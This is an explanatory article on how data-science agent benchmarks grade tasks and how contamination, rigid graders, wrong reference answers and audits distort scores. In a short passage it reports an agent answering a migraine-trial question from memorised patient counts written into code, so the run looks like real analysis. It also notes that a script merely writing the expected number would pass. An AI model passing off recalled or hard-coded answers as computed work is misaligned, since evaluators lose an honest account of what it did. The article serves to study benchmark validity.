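# Do executable benchmarks measure the competence of data-science agents?

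## How data-science benchmarks set and grade their tasks

Data scientists handle and analyse data to help people make decisions. Much of their work is writing short programs that load a spreadsheet, remove faulty rows, join two tables, compute a statistic, or fit a model that predicts one column from the others. Large language models write such code well, and researchers have built agents around them to take over the work. A data-science agent is a language model, with the software around it, that writes and runs code to analyse data over many steps. In *Measuring Data Science Automation*, Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025) distinguish agents, which choose their own sequence of steps, from assistants, which a person directs one step at a time.

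Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks for data-science agents use execution-based grading, which scores what the agent's code produces when it runs (a value, a table, a file, a set of predictions), not how the code reads. Each task has a stored reference answer, and a grader (a script or another model) compares the agent's output with it. The published result is usually the share of tasks passed. Readers then take that share as a measure of competence, but the share alone is not enough to support that conclusion.

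### One task from prompt to grade

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *DSAgentBench*, built 275 tasks that an agent carries out on a working Ubuntu desktop with a code editor, notebooks, a terminal and a browser. In one of them the agent has to compute a Pearson correlation coefficient and save it to a file. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. For two columns x and y with means x̄ and ȳ it is

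r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The benchmark first loads a clean copy of the virtual machine, puts the data in place and opens the applications. The agent then receives a written instruction. Prompts in DSAgentBench tend to specify the output exactly. One prompt, for a different task, gives the script's name and folder, the three settings to compare and the one-line format of the summary file. The agent works in a loop, receiving a screenshot and responding with a mouse or keyboard action. For the correlation task, it would open the editor, type a few lines of Python that load the data and compute r, run the script and check what it prints. The agent works without help, a setting known as full autonomy. The run ends when the agent signals that it has finished, gives up, or has used 15 actions.

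A fixed Python script then grades the result. It checks that the required file exists, reads the coefficient from it and compares it with the expected value, allowing a difference of up to 0.01. If the expected value were 0.62, an answer of 0.615 would pass and an answer of 0.60 would fail. The grading scripts for numerical tasks in this benchmark also check that the agent's own script exists and runs, and they give partial credit for intermediate results. Each task gets a score between 0 and 1, and Rahman and colleagues count 0.95 or more as a success.

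Suppose some cells in the two columns are empty. One agent drops the incomplete rows, and another fills the gaps with the column average, which usually pulls the correlation towards zero. With few gaps, both agents pass because their answers are within 0.01 of the expected value, but with many gaps one of them fails, regardless of whether a statistician would approve of its method. A script that only wrote 0.62 to the file would also pass all these checks.

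### The parts of a task and the working loop

*DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brings several existing benchmarks into one framework and writes each task in a common format, the tuple (D, P, M, Z). D is the data files, P is the prompt, with the instruction and any background, M is the metric and its settings, and Z is metadata such as the task's category and subject. In the correlation task, D is the dataset, P is the written instruction, M is the comparison with its tolerance of 0.01, and Z would record that the task belongs to exploratory analysis. DSAgentBench has its own notation, which replaces the data files with the starting state of the whole computer. This matters because an unexpected pop-up window on a desktop becomes part of the task.

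DSGym divides its tasks into data analysis and data prediction. In an analysis task, the agent answers a question by analysing data files. In a prediction task, it receives training data and submits predictions for a separate test set. In both, the agent writes its reasoning and a block of code, the environment runs the code and returns the output, and the agent repeats this until it submits an answer. The code runs in a Jupyter kernel, a Python session that keeps its variables between steps. The agent can read the data files but cannot change them, and grading takes place in a separate, clean process so that nothing left over from the run can affect it.

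A complete run shows which errors this loop corrects and which it misses. *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 450 questions taken from the daily work of analysts at the payments company Adyen. One question is which fee rules applied to a certain merchant on the tenth day of 2023. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the files, read the manual and wrote code to look up the merchant. The code crashed because it was written for named entries and the file held a list. The agent used the error message to repair the lookup. It then inspected the fee table, found 37 payments for that day, matched them against the rules and submitted 32 fee numbers.

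The answer was wrong. Some fees depend on the merchant's fraud rate and other payment statistics for the month. The agent had loaded the manual containing this information near the start, but its code never calculated these statistics, so the list included fees that did not apply. This is a silent error, a wrong result that looks normal and comes from code that runs without crashing. Running the code had exposed the earlier crash within one step because it produced an error message, but the missing filter gave the agent no signal to return to the manual.

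### From code snippets to pipelines

Earlier tasks were shorter. DS-1000 (2023) has 1,000 short coding problems, and Testini and colleagues class it with the tests of assistants. DA-Code (2024) has 500 tasks that an agent works through over several steps in a sandbox, and DABstep (2025) requires agents to combine tables with written manuals. Other 2025 benchmarks tested whole pipelines, which are chains of programs that turn raw data into a finished result. *ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025) has 100 tasks in which the agent pulls data from databases, web services and files, loads it into a data warehouse and reshapes it there. Together the tasks require 203 finished tables. *KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) has 104 tasks over about 1,700 files from fields such as archaeology and wildfire prevention. Agents must find the relevant files, and the astronomy collection alone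 has more than 1,500. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes both pipeline building and open-ended business problems among its 210 tasks.

### What graders can and cannot detect

As outputs grew from single values to tables and reports, graders had to change. Matching against a stored answer is still the standard method across language-model testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, 17.1% used a model as judge, and 13.0% used human ratings. Data-science benchmarks use several kinds of grader.

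The correlation task illustrates the simplest grading method, which compares an answer with a stored value and allows a tolerance. DABstep's version first standardizes the format of both answers, so that "$42.00" counts as equal to "42". It ignores the order of lists unless the task requires one, and it accepts strings that are more than 95% similar. The description of the method gives 10⁻⁴ as an example of the numerical tolerance, while the pseudocode sets it at 10⁻². The difference hardly matters for large sums of money, but it does for a fraud rate. If the reference answer is 0.120, an answer of 0.127 passes at 10⁻² and fails at 10⁻⁴. Egg and colleagues also had two people judge 75 model answers, and the script agreed with the human verdict on all of them, though their confidence interval is compatible with an error rate of almost 4%. The annotators worked from the stored answers, so their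 agreement supports the comparison step but does not show whether the stored answers are right.

Some graders give partial credit for near misses. In KramaBench, an approximate number scores 1/(1 + e), where e is the relative error |ŷ − y|/|y| between the answer ŷ and the reference y. An answer that is 10% off scores 0.91. By this formula, an answer of zero scores 0.5 on any question whose true answer is not zero, because its relative error is always 1. KramaBench scores lists by F1, which balances the share of submitted items that are correct against the share of correct items that the agent submitted. DABstep gave the overlong fee list no credit, but KramaBench's rule would have given it some because it contained every fee that applied. Both benchmarks grade only the answer, so how the agent reached it does not affect the score.

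Column-by-column table matching is a much stricter test of the output. ELT-Bench applies it to the finished tables, after a lighter check on the loading stage. In that earlier check, a script only compares the number of rows in each loaded source table with the number in the original. This catches the common mistake of starting the same loading job more than once, since three runs turn a table of 100 rows into one of 300, but it misses damaged values if the number of rows is right. For the finished tables, the grader sorts the rows by a key, exports them and compares them with the reference table. Every column in the reference must match, though Jin and colleagues permit extra columns because these do no harm. One such table lists customers, with a column for the date of each customer's most expensive order and a rule for breaking ties. Code that handles most customers correctly but gets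 the ties wrong will fail, so a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass. However, a table with one faulty column also fails, just as an empty table does.

Prediction tasks need a different grading method because many different models could be acceptable. The grader scores the agent's predictions on held-out data, which are rows whose outcomes the agent has not seen. The metric may be accuracy or, for numerical predictions, the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. DSGym draws many of these tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, so that Nie and colleagues can report whether an agent beats the median entrant or would win a medal. DSAgentBench instead sets a minimum score, such as an accuracy of 0.7. Grading on held-out data only works if the agent cannot access the test outcomes or influence the scoring. In *Automating ML for Science*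 (2026), a separate evaluation agent therefore computes the score, using the benchmark's standard code instead of code that the competing agent wrote.

Held-out scoring lets an agent use any method and directly measures predictive accuracy on the test rows, but it does not show where that accuracy came from. A model may depend on information that would not be available when the prediction is made, a fault called data leakage. For example, a hospital model might predict a diagnosis from the drug prescribed for it. If the test rows also list the drug, the model scores well, but it would be useless for patients who have not yet been diagnosed and prescribed the drug.

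Some benchmarks use a model as judge for charts, reports and pipeline designs, because comparing these with a stored value is of little use. About 10% of DSAgentBench tasks involve a judge. Scripts first check that a chart exists and has the required labels and data, then GPT-4o rates its clarity and fit to the task, or Gemini 2.5 Pro does if GPT-4o made the chart. KramaBench uses a judge in a side measurement of pipeline design. Annotators listed the functions that any correct solution must contain, and the score is the fraction that the judge finds in the agent's code. This assesses the agent's method, which the other graders do not. But the judge works from the text of the code, so this measurement is not execution-based, and a program can contain every required step and still carry out one of them wrongly. Judges also make errors. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and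 Bedar, 2026) points out that a score inherits the biases of the judging model, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends pilot experiments on a judge's accuracy and consistency.

### Reliability, validity and grading errors

Whether a test gives the same result when repeated is a separate question from whether the result means what people take it to mean.

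A benchmark is reliable if repeated runs give similar results. Rahman and colleagues ran two of their agents a second time, and each total changed by less than one percentage point. This suggests that the totals are stable, although two runs can reach the same total while passing different tasks. Reliability also does not show that the grading is correct, since a broken grader that failed every answer would be perfectly reliable.

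Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where a construct is a quantity, such as intelligence, that nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two classic criteria to language models. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). For data-science agents, this would mean that DABstep and KramaBench rank agents in a similar order, and that a test of operating a desktop ranks them differently. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

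Grading errors threaten validity most directly, either by failing acceptable work (a false fail) or by passing unacceptable work (a false pass). Zhu and colleagues give an example of false passes from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that includes some deliberately impossible requests. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. They also cite work in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3% through false fails. Closer to data science, *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) argues that faults in ELT-Bench led it to understate what agents can do.

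A little algebra shows how the two errors combine. Let p be the share of tasks on which the agent's work is acceptable, f the share of acceptable work that the grader fails, and g the share of unacceptable work that it passes. The expected score is

S = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

Suppose a hypothetical grader errs 10% of the time in each direction, so that f = g = 0.1. An agent with p = 0.5 scores 0.50 because the errors cancel. An agent with p = 0.1 scores 0.18, nearly double its true rate, while one with p = 0.9 scores only 0.82. False passes raise the scores of weak agents and false fails lower those of strong ones, so the scores are closer together than the abilities are. A fault that causes false fails can therefore matter little when a benchmark is new and agents fail most of it, then become the main obstacle to a high score a year later.

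### From score to competence

Zhu and colleagues reduce the soundness of an agent benchmark to two conditions. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question (task validity), and a passing grade should truly indicate that it solved the task (outcome validity). Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws of the first kind and seven had flaws of the second. For data science it helps to divide these conditions further. The inference from "the agent scored X" to "the agent is this competent" depends on eight premises:

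1. The task needs the data. An agent that can answer from memory, or from the wording of the question, need not have analysed anything.
2. The reference answer is right, and the grader accepts correct work.
3. The question has only one defensible answer, or else the grader accepts all of them.
4. A right answer, or a good predictive score, means that the work behind it was sound.
5. The total reflects how much of the work the agent can do, more than where the authors put the pass mark or how many steps must all succeed before anything counts.
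6. When an agent working entirely alone fails, it fails for lack of data-science skill. An ambiguous instruction, a desktop that the agent cannot operate or a limit on steps can produce the same zero.
7. The score depends mainly on skill, and would come out much the same with another grader, on another run, or with another harness (the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and limits).
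8. The tasks resemble real data-science work closely enough for the score to predict performance there.

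## Whether tasks can be answered without the data

Nie and colleagues checked whether benchmarks that supply data files with every question test an agent's ability to analyse those files. They gave agents the questions from three existing benchmarks without the files and compared the results with those from ordinary runs. They disabled web search in their evaluations so that the agents could not look up the answers.

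The three benchmarks require different kinds of answers. QRData's questions on statistics and causation come from textbooks, and some are multiple choice. DAEval has short analysis questions whose answers go into fixed fields, such as the number of rows left after cleaning a passenger list (204) and the median age used to fill its gaps (36). *DiscoveryBench* (Majumder, Surana and colleagues, 2025) aims to test whether language models can find and verify hypotheses "purely from a set of provided datasets".

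When agents did not have the data files, their accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval, 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. They therefore kept more than half of their accuracy on DiscoveryBench and QRData.

### How much accuracy survives, and how much of it is luck

These figures read most naturally as relative drops:

relative drop = (accuracy with data − accuracy without data) / accuracy with data

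With access to the files, leading models answer about 60% of questions correctly on DSGym's cleaned version of QRData. From a score of 60%, a relative drop of 40.5% without the files would leave 35.7%. On DAEval, where leading models score about 90%, a relative drop of 86.8% would leave about 12%.

Some of the 35.7% is luck. An agent that knows nothing still gets a third of three-option questions right. Let b be the score that blind guessing would earn on the whole benchmark. Subtracting b from both accuracies leaves the difference between them unchanged but makes the denominator smaller:

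corrected drop = (accuracy with data − accuracy without data) / (accuracy with data − b)

If half the questions had three options and the other half needed numbers that nobody could guess, b would be 16.7%, and the drop in the example would rise from 40.5% to 56%. If every question had three options, b would be 33.3% and the drop would be 91%, so nearly all of the no-data score would come from guessing. Nie and colleagues report the drops without correcting for guessing, so the QRData figure understates how much the agents depended on the files. Guessing also helps explain why the DAEval result was so different, since an agent is very unlikely to guess both 204 and 36 correctly.

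The experiment also reveals little about what agents do when they have the files. An agent that could have guessed an answer may still open the table and compute it properly. But the no-data result shows that a pass on such a question is weak evidence of analysis, because the agent could have passed without analyzing the data.

### General knowledge, wording and memory

Agents answer some tasks correctly without the data for several reasons besides luck. One is general knowledge. In a QRData question that comes with a file called smoking.csv, the agent has to say whether the variable "smoke" is numerical or categorical. An agent without the file reasoned that a variable with this name usually records whether someone smokes, and correctly answered "categorical".

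Knowing what column names tend to mean is a real skill, but a good analyst would still look at the column, because another dataset might use the same name for the number of cigarettes smoked per day. An agent can get this question right by guessing from the name, so the question doesn't test whether it would check.

Memory is a more serious problem. Another QRData question asks which group in a trial of acupuncture for migraine had the higher percentage of patients free of pain after 24 hours. The agent recognized the trial as a textbook example, then searched its folders for data files and found none. It wrote the results into its code from memory, with 10 of 43 patients pain-free in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group. The code printed 23.26% and 4.35%, and the agent correctly answered "treatment group". Nie and colleagues attribute this to contamination, meaning that the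 test material was in the model's training data. Execution-based grading cannot detect the problem, because the code ran and produced the right answer. Even to a person skimming the transcript, it would look like an ordinary comparison of two percentages.

The wording of a question can also give the answer away. In one QRData item, the agent had to choose the more likely causal relationship. Options A and B were both "L tibia pain causes L tibia pain", and option C was that no causal relationship exists. Two identical options cannot both be the single right answer, so a test-taker who has never seen the data will pick C, which was the stored answer. Nie and colleagues removed this item by hand as invalid because two options were the same. Other clues, such as one option that is much more plausible than the rest, are harder to spot.

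The answer alone is rarely enough to identify which of these causes produced it. "Treatment group" could come from a random guess, a reasonable expectation that treatment beats a sham, or a memory of the trial. Only the exact patient counts in the transcript point to memory. In a January 2026 blog post, Nie and colleagues nevertheless attributed the problem to information that models memorized during training. Their own "smoke" example does not fit that explanation, and in the plain-language summary of the conference version they mention common patterns as well as memory.

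The distinction matters for predicting how an agent will do on new data, because general knowledge usually carries over and a remembered trial result does not. General knowledge can still cause errors when a dataset breaks the convention. Benchmark authors could separate the two by editing the files, for instance by swapping the outcomes of the two migraine groups. An agent would then have to read the data, rather than rely on memory, to answer "control group".

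### Filtering out the guessable questions

DSGym removes questions that models can answer without the data files. Nie and colleagues first reviewed every item by hand and removed or repaired the faulty ones. They then ran five leading models on the remaining questions without the files and dropped any question that at least three of the models answered correctly.

The majority rule makes lucky guesses less likely to remove a question that requires the data, but they still can, particularly when the question has few options. If five models guess independently, at least three will be right 50% of the time with two options, 21% with three and 10% with four.

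The filter also keeps questions that it should arguably delete. A question that two of the five models can answer from memory always stays in. In the worst case, every remaining question would be of this kind, and the five models would still average 40% without any data. The true figure is presumably far lower, but measuring it would require a second no-data run on the filtered set. The result also depends on the choice of models, because a newer model trained on more text may answer from memory questions that none of the original five could.

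Removing the guessable questions from the same error-free QRData set lowered every model's score, by up to about 21% in relative terms. This comparison differs from the one behind the 40.5% drop because the agents had the files both times and only the set of questions changed. If the filter removed 30 of 100 questions, for example, an agent that had passed 27 of those 30 and 33 of the other 70 would go from 60% to 47%, a relative drop of about 21%.

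Small open-weight models lost the most. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that such models rely more on shortcuts. That may be right, but the same pattern could appear without shortcuts. A question that most models can answer without the file is probably also easy with it, as the "smoke" question is, and removing easy questions hurts weak models more than strong ones. The comparison does not show which explanation is correct. Under either one, weak and strong agents scored closer together on the unfiltered benchmark than on the questions that remained.

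Filtering tends to remove questions whose true answer is the expected one, because models can guess those without the data. The remaining questions will have surprising answers more often than the questions in an analyst's ordinary work. This helps test whether an agent reads the data, but it makes the filtered score a poorer guide to how often the agent would be right in everyday use.

New questions also need to be checked for whether they can be answered without the data. Nie and colleagues added 90 biology questions based on published research, and accepted each one only after a second expert had attempted it from the prompt and data. This tests whether a question is clear and solvable, but not whether it needs the data. One question offers a choice of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Another asks which cell type best matches the largest cluster of cells in tissue from the aorta. The stored answer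 is smooth muscle, which a biologist might well guess because the wall of the aorta contains so much of it. Still, guessing does not seem to answer many of the questions, since Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored only 4.44% on the set with the data available.

DSGym guards against memorisation in its harder prediction tasks mainly by using newer Kaggle contests, but the oldest of these dates from 2017, long before any current model was trained.

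### A benchmark with almost no guessable answers

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongDS, a benchmark built from public Kaggle notebooks, which are documents that combine code, results and commentary. Memorization is a particular concern here because a model could have seen both the data and a finished analysis of it during training. Each of the 68 tasks is a session in which a user makes about 33 successive requests, and the agent's answer to each request counts separately.

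Xu and colleagues gave two models the task context and the questions but no data files. GPT-5.4 scored 1.72%, down from 43.50% in the main experiment, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 1.24%, down from 31.97%. The relative drop is 96% for both models, compared with 40.5% on QRData. Both models are recent, so a lack of general knowledge probably doesn't explain the low scores.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much text the tasks share with the notebooks behind them. They split each text into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n consecutive words or symbols, and calculated what share of the n-grams in one text also occur in the other. They included the questions, the solution code and the answers. On average, 2.32% of runs of length four matched, compared with 0.94% of runs of length thirteen. Long matches are better evidence of copying because short ones, such as a standard line of code,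 are common in unrelated texts.

For the longest runs, the standard deviation is 2.73 percentage points, almost three times the mean. Because overlap cannot be negative, this suggests that most tasks share almost nothing with their source while a few share considerably more. The overlap measure misses paraphrase, and it compares each task only with its own source notebook, although a popular Kaggle dataset may have many notebooks by other people. The no-data test is stronger evidence because it would detect a remembered answer from any source.

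Several features of the questions could explain why agents can answer so few of them without the data. The most obvious is that LongDS often requires several numbers at once, such as a ranked list of items with a score for each. There are 720 ways to choose and order three items out of ten, so a random guess at such a ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of being right, and the agent would still need the scores.

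The requests also depart from the original notebooks, because Xu and colleagues added steps in which the user changes a definition, tries a different assumption or returns to an earlier version of the analysis. In a session about Netflix, the user temporarily changes the cutoff for a long film and, in a later request, goes back to scores from twelve requests earlier, before a penalty was added. The original notebook does not contain these results, so an agent could not get them by recalling it.

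Finally, many requests make little sense alone. A typical request depends directly on about three earlier ones, the farthest of which is on average 11.3 requests back, so an agent that cannot compute the early results has no basis for the later ones. Xu and colleagues also deleted some reminders of earlier filters and definitions from the wording, which leaves fewer clues in the text.

Xu and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. DAEval offers a partial comparison. Its questions are short and independent, but its use of fixed numerical fields coincided with a drop of 86.8%, which suggests that the answer format prevents much of the guessing. If so, simpler benchmarks could prevent most guessing by replacing options with computed values, without using long sessions. The acupuncture question, for example, could require both percentages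 to two decimal places. That would defeat guesses based on general knowledge, but not the agent that remembered the patient counts. Preventing that would require changing the data or the analysis, as LongDS does.

Even then the protection may not last, because Xu and colleagues have released LongDS, and its questions and reference answers could end up in the training data of later models. The no-data score of 1.72% applies only to GPT-5.4, so each new model would need its own test.

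## When correct work is marked wrong, and how audits find it

An agent can also read the data, analyse it soundly and still score zero. These false fails have three sources: a grader that accepts only one format, an instruction with several reasonable readings, and a reference answer that is wrong. ELT-Bench contains clear cases of all three. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues traced hundreds of the benchmark's mismatches to their causes.

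### Three columns that failed

One ELT-Bench task requires a table of countries with a column for growth in gross national product (GNP), described only as "The GNP growth rate of the country." The agent divided the change in GNP by the earlier GNP and got 0.0441 for Aruba. The reference table has 4.41, the same growth as a percentage. All 178 countries with a value differed by a factor of exactly 100, and because the grading script compared the values as text, none matched. The agent's calculation was right, and the word "rate" doesn't indicate that the answer should be a percentage. Rigid graders also reject correct answers outside data science. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a benchmark that rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" because the stored answer was "$5".

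A second column asks how many matches each European football team won in "the 2010 season". Football seasons usually run from one summer to the next, so this could mean 2009/10, 2010/11 or the calendar year 2010. The agent chose 2009/10 and counted 16 wins for the Polish club Ruch Chorzów, where the reference has 10. Its counts matched the reference for about 40% of teams, in some cases only because the team won the same number of matches in both seasons. The reference values fit 2010/11 perfectly, but nothing in the description favours that season over 2009/10.

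In the third case, a table of 91,966 posts from an online community has a column that should be 1 for posts by "the most influential user" and 0 for all others. The reference table marks 56 posts as 1, all by two users who each have a reputation score of exactly 995 and rank 306th and 307th in the community. The top-ranked user has a reputation of 87,393, but that user's posts are marked 0. Zanoli and colleagues tried five ordinary meanings of "influential", such as the highest reputation or the most posts, and none reproduced the column. Each matched between 98% and 99.8% of the rows, but a column of all zeros would match 99.94%. Only a filter for a reputation of 995 gave a perfect match, and the task doesn't mention that filter.

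"Most influential" is also vague, but an agent could try every sensible reading of this column and still fail, whereas one sensible reading of the football column passes.

### How the auditors traced 660 mismatches

Zanoli and colleagues first reran the uncorrected benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of Claude Sonnet 3.5. They kept SWE-Agent, one of the harnesses from the original ELT-Bench study. The new model raised the share of tasks in which the agent loaded all the source data from 37% to 96%, and the number of finished tables that passed from 2 to 46 out of 203.

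The audit covered the failures that remained. Of the 100 tasks, 4 failed at loading, 6 more ended before the agent had created the required tables, and 9 passed on every table. In the other 81 tasks, 660 columns across 136 tables did not match the reference.

For each of these tasks, the auditors gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, the column descriptions, the source data, the reference tables and the agent's work, including its queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The model had to explain every mismatch and test each explanation by writing a query that reproduced the stored column in every row. It did this for 630 columns. In the football case, changing the season to 2010/11 was enough to reproduce the column, which showed that the agent had counted correctly and had only read the season differently. For the other 30 columns, no reasonable query reproduced the stored values.

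A data engineer then read all the reports, checked the evidence and assigned each column to one cause. The engineer did not correct the substance of any diagnosis. The model may have been very accurate, but a reviewer who starts from a confident, well-documented report may also be slow to overturn it.

Three other annotators sorted a random sample of 50 columns to test whether the categories were reproducible. Because annotators sometimes agree by luck, Zanoli and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this:

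κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, with a κ of 0.85, which implies a chance agreement of about 64%. They agreed 79.3% of the time on the exact cause, choosing from 14 categories, with a κ of 0.76. Because the annotators worked from the model-written reports, their agreement shows that different people draw the same conclusion from a report, but it is much weaker evidence that the reports are right.

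| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: faulty query logic | 221 | 33.5% |
| Agent: wrong way of joining tables | 157 | 23.8% |
| Agent: other errors | 64 | 9.7% |
| Benchmark: grader too rigid | 156 | 23.6% |
| Benchmark: ambiguous description | 32 | 4.8% |
| Benchmark: wrong reference answer | 30 | 4.5% |

The agent was at fault for 442 columns (67%) and the benchmark for 218 (33%). Many of the agent's errors were ordinary SQL mistakes. For example, when several films shared the highest replacement cost, its query returned only one of them, chosen arbitrarily. Gaps in subject knowledge explained only 16 mismatches.

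### What the corrections changed

The auditors corrected two of the three kinds of benchmark fault. They rewrote the grading script so that it ignores differences between decimals and percentages, between "true" and 1, and between ways of marking a missing value. It also allows small rounding differences and ignores row order unless the task specifies one. Three engineers then judged 50 columns without knowing how either script had graded them. The old script had rejected 20 of these columns that the new one accepted, and a majority of the engineers accepted each of them.

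It also included 15 columns that both scripts rejected, and the engineers accepted 7 of those. If that share held for all 474 such columns, about 220 of them would be correct work, which is more than the whole audit had attributed to the benchmark. With only 15 columns, the true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 73%. The paper also contradicts itself about this group, saying elsewhere that neither script agreed with the engineers on any of the 15. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that 33% is too low.

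Wrong reference answers proved harder to repair. Three engineers wrote their own queries for the 30 suspect columns, without seeing the stored values or the model's proposals. On average, pairs of engineers got the same result for only 57.8% of the columns, and for 6 columns all three results differed. At least two engineers agreed on each of the other 24, and the model's proposed replacement matched theirs for 10 of those. The auditors concluded that they had no reliable replacement values, so they deleted the 30 columns, out of 2,494 in the benchmark, and kept the rest of each table. They deliberately kept the 32 ambiguous columns.

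With both corrections, the number of tables passed rose from 46 to 66 of 203, or from 22.7% to 32.5%. The new script alone raised it to 61, and deleting the columns alone raised it to 50. The separate gains total 19, not 20, so one table must have needed both corrections. Most of the improvement came from the new script, which accepts correct answers in another format. The engineers' blind check also supports this correction best.

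The auditors had found the faults by studying one agent's failures, so the corrections might have helped only that agent. To check, they tested a second agent, which used the same model in a simpler harness based on ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions. It gained even more, going from 41 tables to 66. SWE-Agent had led by five tables on the original benchmark, but the two agents tied on the corrected one, although they did not pass the same 66 tables. The false fails had therefore affected the agents' relative performance as well as their scores.

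Zanoli and colleagues also report that 82.7% of the failed tasks contained at least one error in the benchmark. Of the 157 tables that had failed, only 20 turned into passes. The other 137, or 87%, still failed, so the benchmark errors do not explain most of the failures.

The two results are compatible because they count different things. The 82.7% is the share of audited tasks (67 of 81) with a benchmark error in at least one column. The audited tasks had about eight mismatched columns each. If each mismatch had an independent one-in-three chance of being the benchmark's fault, 96% of tasks with eight mismatches would contain at least one benchmark error, so a high percentage was almost inevitable. A table passes only when all its columns match, so correcting the benchmark's errors does not make it pass if the agent also made one. Of the 81 tasks, 55 had both kinds of error, 14 had only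 agent errors, and 12 had only benchmark errors.

A complete correction should have changed those 12 tasks from wrong to right. The number of tasks with every table right rose from 9 to 18, so about three are still marked wrong, presumably because they include ambiguous columns that the auditors kept. The corrected score of 32.5% is the more useful number for someone deciding whether to trust an agent with this work, though it means the agent still got about two tables in three wrong.

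### An audit that began with the answer key

Tengjun Jin, who led the work on ELT-Bench and took part in its audit, also led an audit of two text-to-SQL benchmarks (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*). In a text-to-SQL test, an agent receives a question in plain English and writes a database query. The grader runs this query and a stored one and compares the results. The task is narrower than building a pipeline, but it is also graded by execution. Jin and colleagues examined the stored questions and queries, whether or not any agent had failed on them.

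The four researchers used SAR-Agent, an auditing agent built on OpenAI's o3 model, to test each stored query by running smaller queries against the database. Two of them independently checked every example it flagged, and all four discussed the cases where the two disagreed. They then looked by hand for similar errors in the same databases. They found faults in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of the widely used BIRD benchmark, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%).

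Some of the faults are plain mistakes. One stored query swaps latitude and longitude, so it searches for weather records around the wrong point. Another uses a column that includes kindergarten, although its question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12. Answers to seven Spider questions fail if they keep their quotation marks, although the questions do not ask for their removal. The most common fault, present in about 58% of the faulty examples in both benchmarks, was a query whose writer had misunderstood the data. For instance, a table might hold several budget rows for one event, and the query would not add them up.

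Not every error makes a verdict wrong, so the share of wrong verdicts can be lower than the 52.8% error rate. For example, some stored queries include boundary values that the question excludes, which changes the result only if a row lies on the boundary. To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues took 100 random questions from BIRD's larger development set, corrected the 48 that had faults and ran 16 open-source agents on both versions.

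Twelve agents scored higher on the corrected questions and four scored lower. CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81% (a relative gain of 31%), while SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52% (a relative loss of 7%). For the average agent, 16.4 verdicts changed from fail to pass and 8.0 from pass to fail. Roughly a quarter of all verdicts changed, although the net change was only about eight points.

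The stored queries for two questions count items without removing duplicates, as if a clinic counted one patient three times after three visits. CHESS removed the duplicates and was marked wrong, while SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake as the annotators and was marked correct. Correcting the answer reversed both verdicts.

Other wrong queries had passed because the data happened not to trigger their errors. One query looks for the slowest lap but sorts the times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00". No lap in the database was long enough for this to matter, so Jin and colleagues added one of just over eleven minutes to make the query return a wrong answer. They changed the data for five other questions in a similar way.

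A reversed verdict does not always prove that the first was wrong. The corrections changed the question in 19 of the 48 corrected examples and the background information in 17, so the agents were sometimes answering a different question. Chance also played some part. For CHESS, 26 verdicts improved but the total rose by only 19, so 7 must have worsened. Only 4 of those 7 were on corrected questions, and the other 3 presumably reflect ordinary variation between runs.

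The ranking changed more than the average score did. MAC-SQL rose from 14th to 5th, and CHESS from 7th to a tie for 1st. The former leader fell to 7th, and the runner-up to 11th. GSR dropped from 4th to 13th even though its score rose slightly, because many others gained more. Jin and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking on the 100 original questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was fairly representative. The correlation between the rankings on the original and corrected versions of those 100 questions was only 0.32.

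With 100 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about five points, so some agents would have changed places even without any corrections. A drop from 0.85 to 0.32 is hard to explain by that error alone. A team that chose an agent from the original leaderboard could well have picked the wrong one. The agents that fell may have learned the annotators' habits, as the duplicates case suggests, but the study did not test this for the agents at the top.

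### Why auditing only failures raises the score

Unlike the BIRD audit, which could raise or lower a score, the ELT-Bench audit could only raise it. Zanoli and colleagues examined columns that the grader had rejected, and every correction either accepted a rejected column or removed a column that the agent had failed. A table that had already passed would still pass, even if it should have failed.

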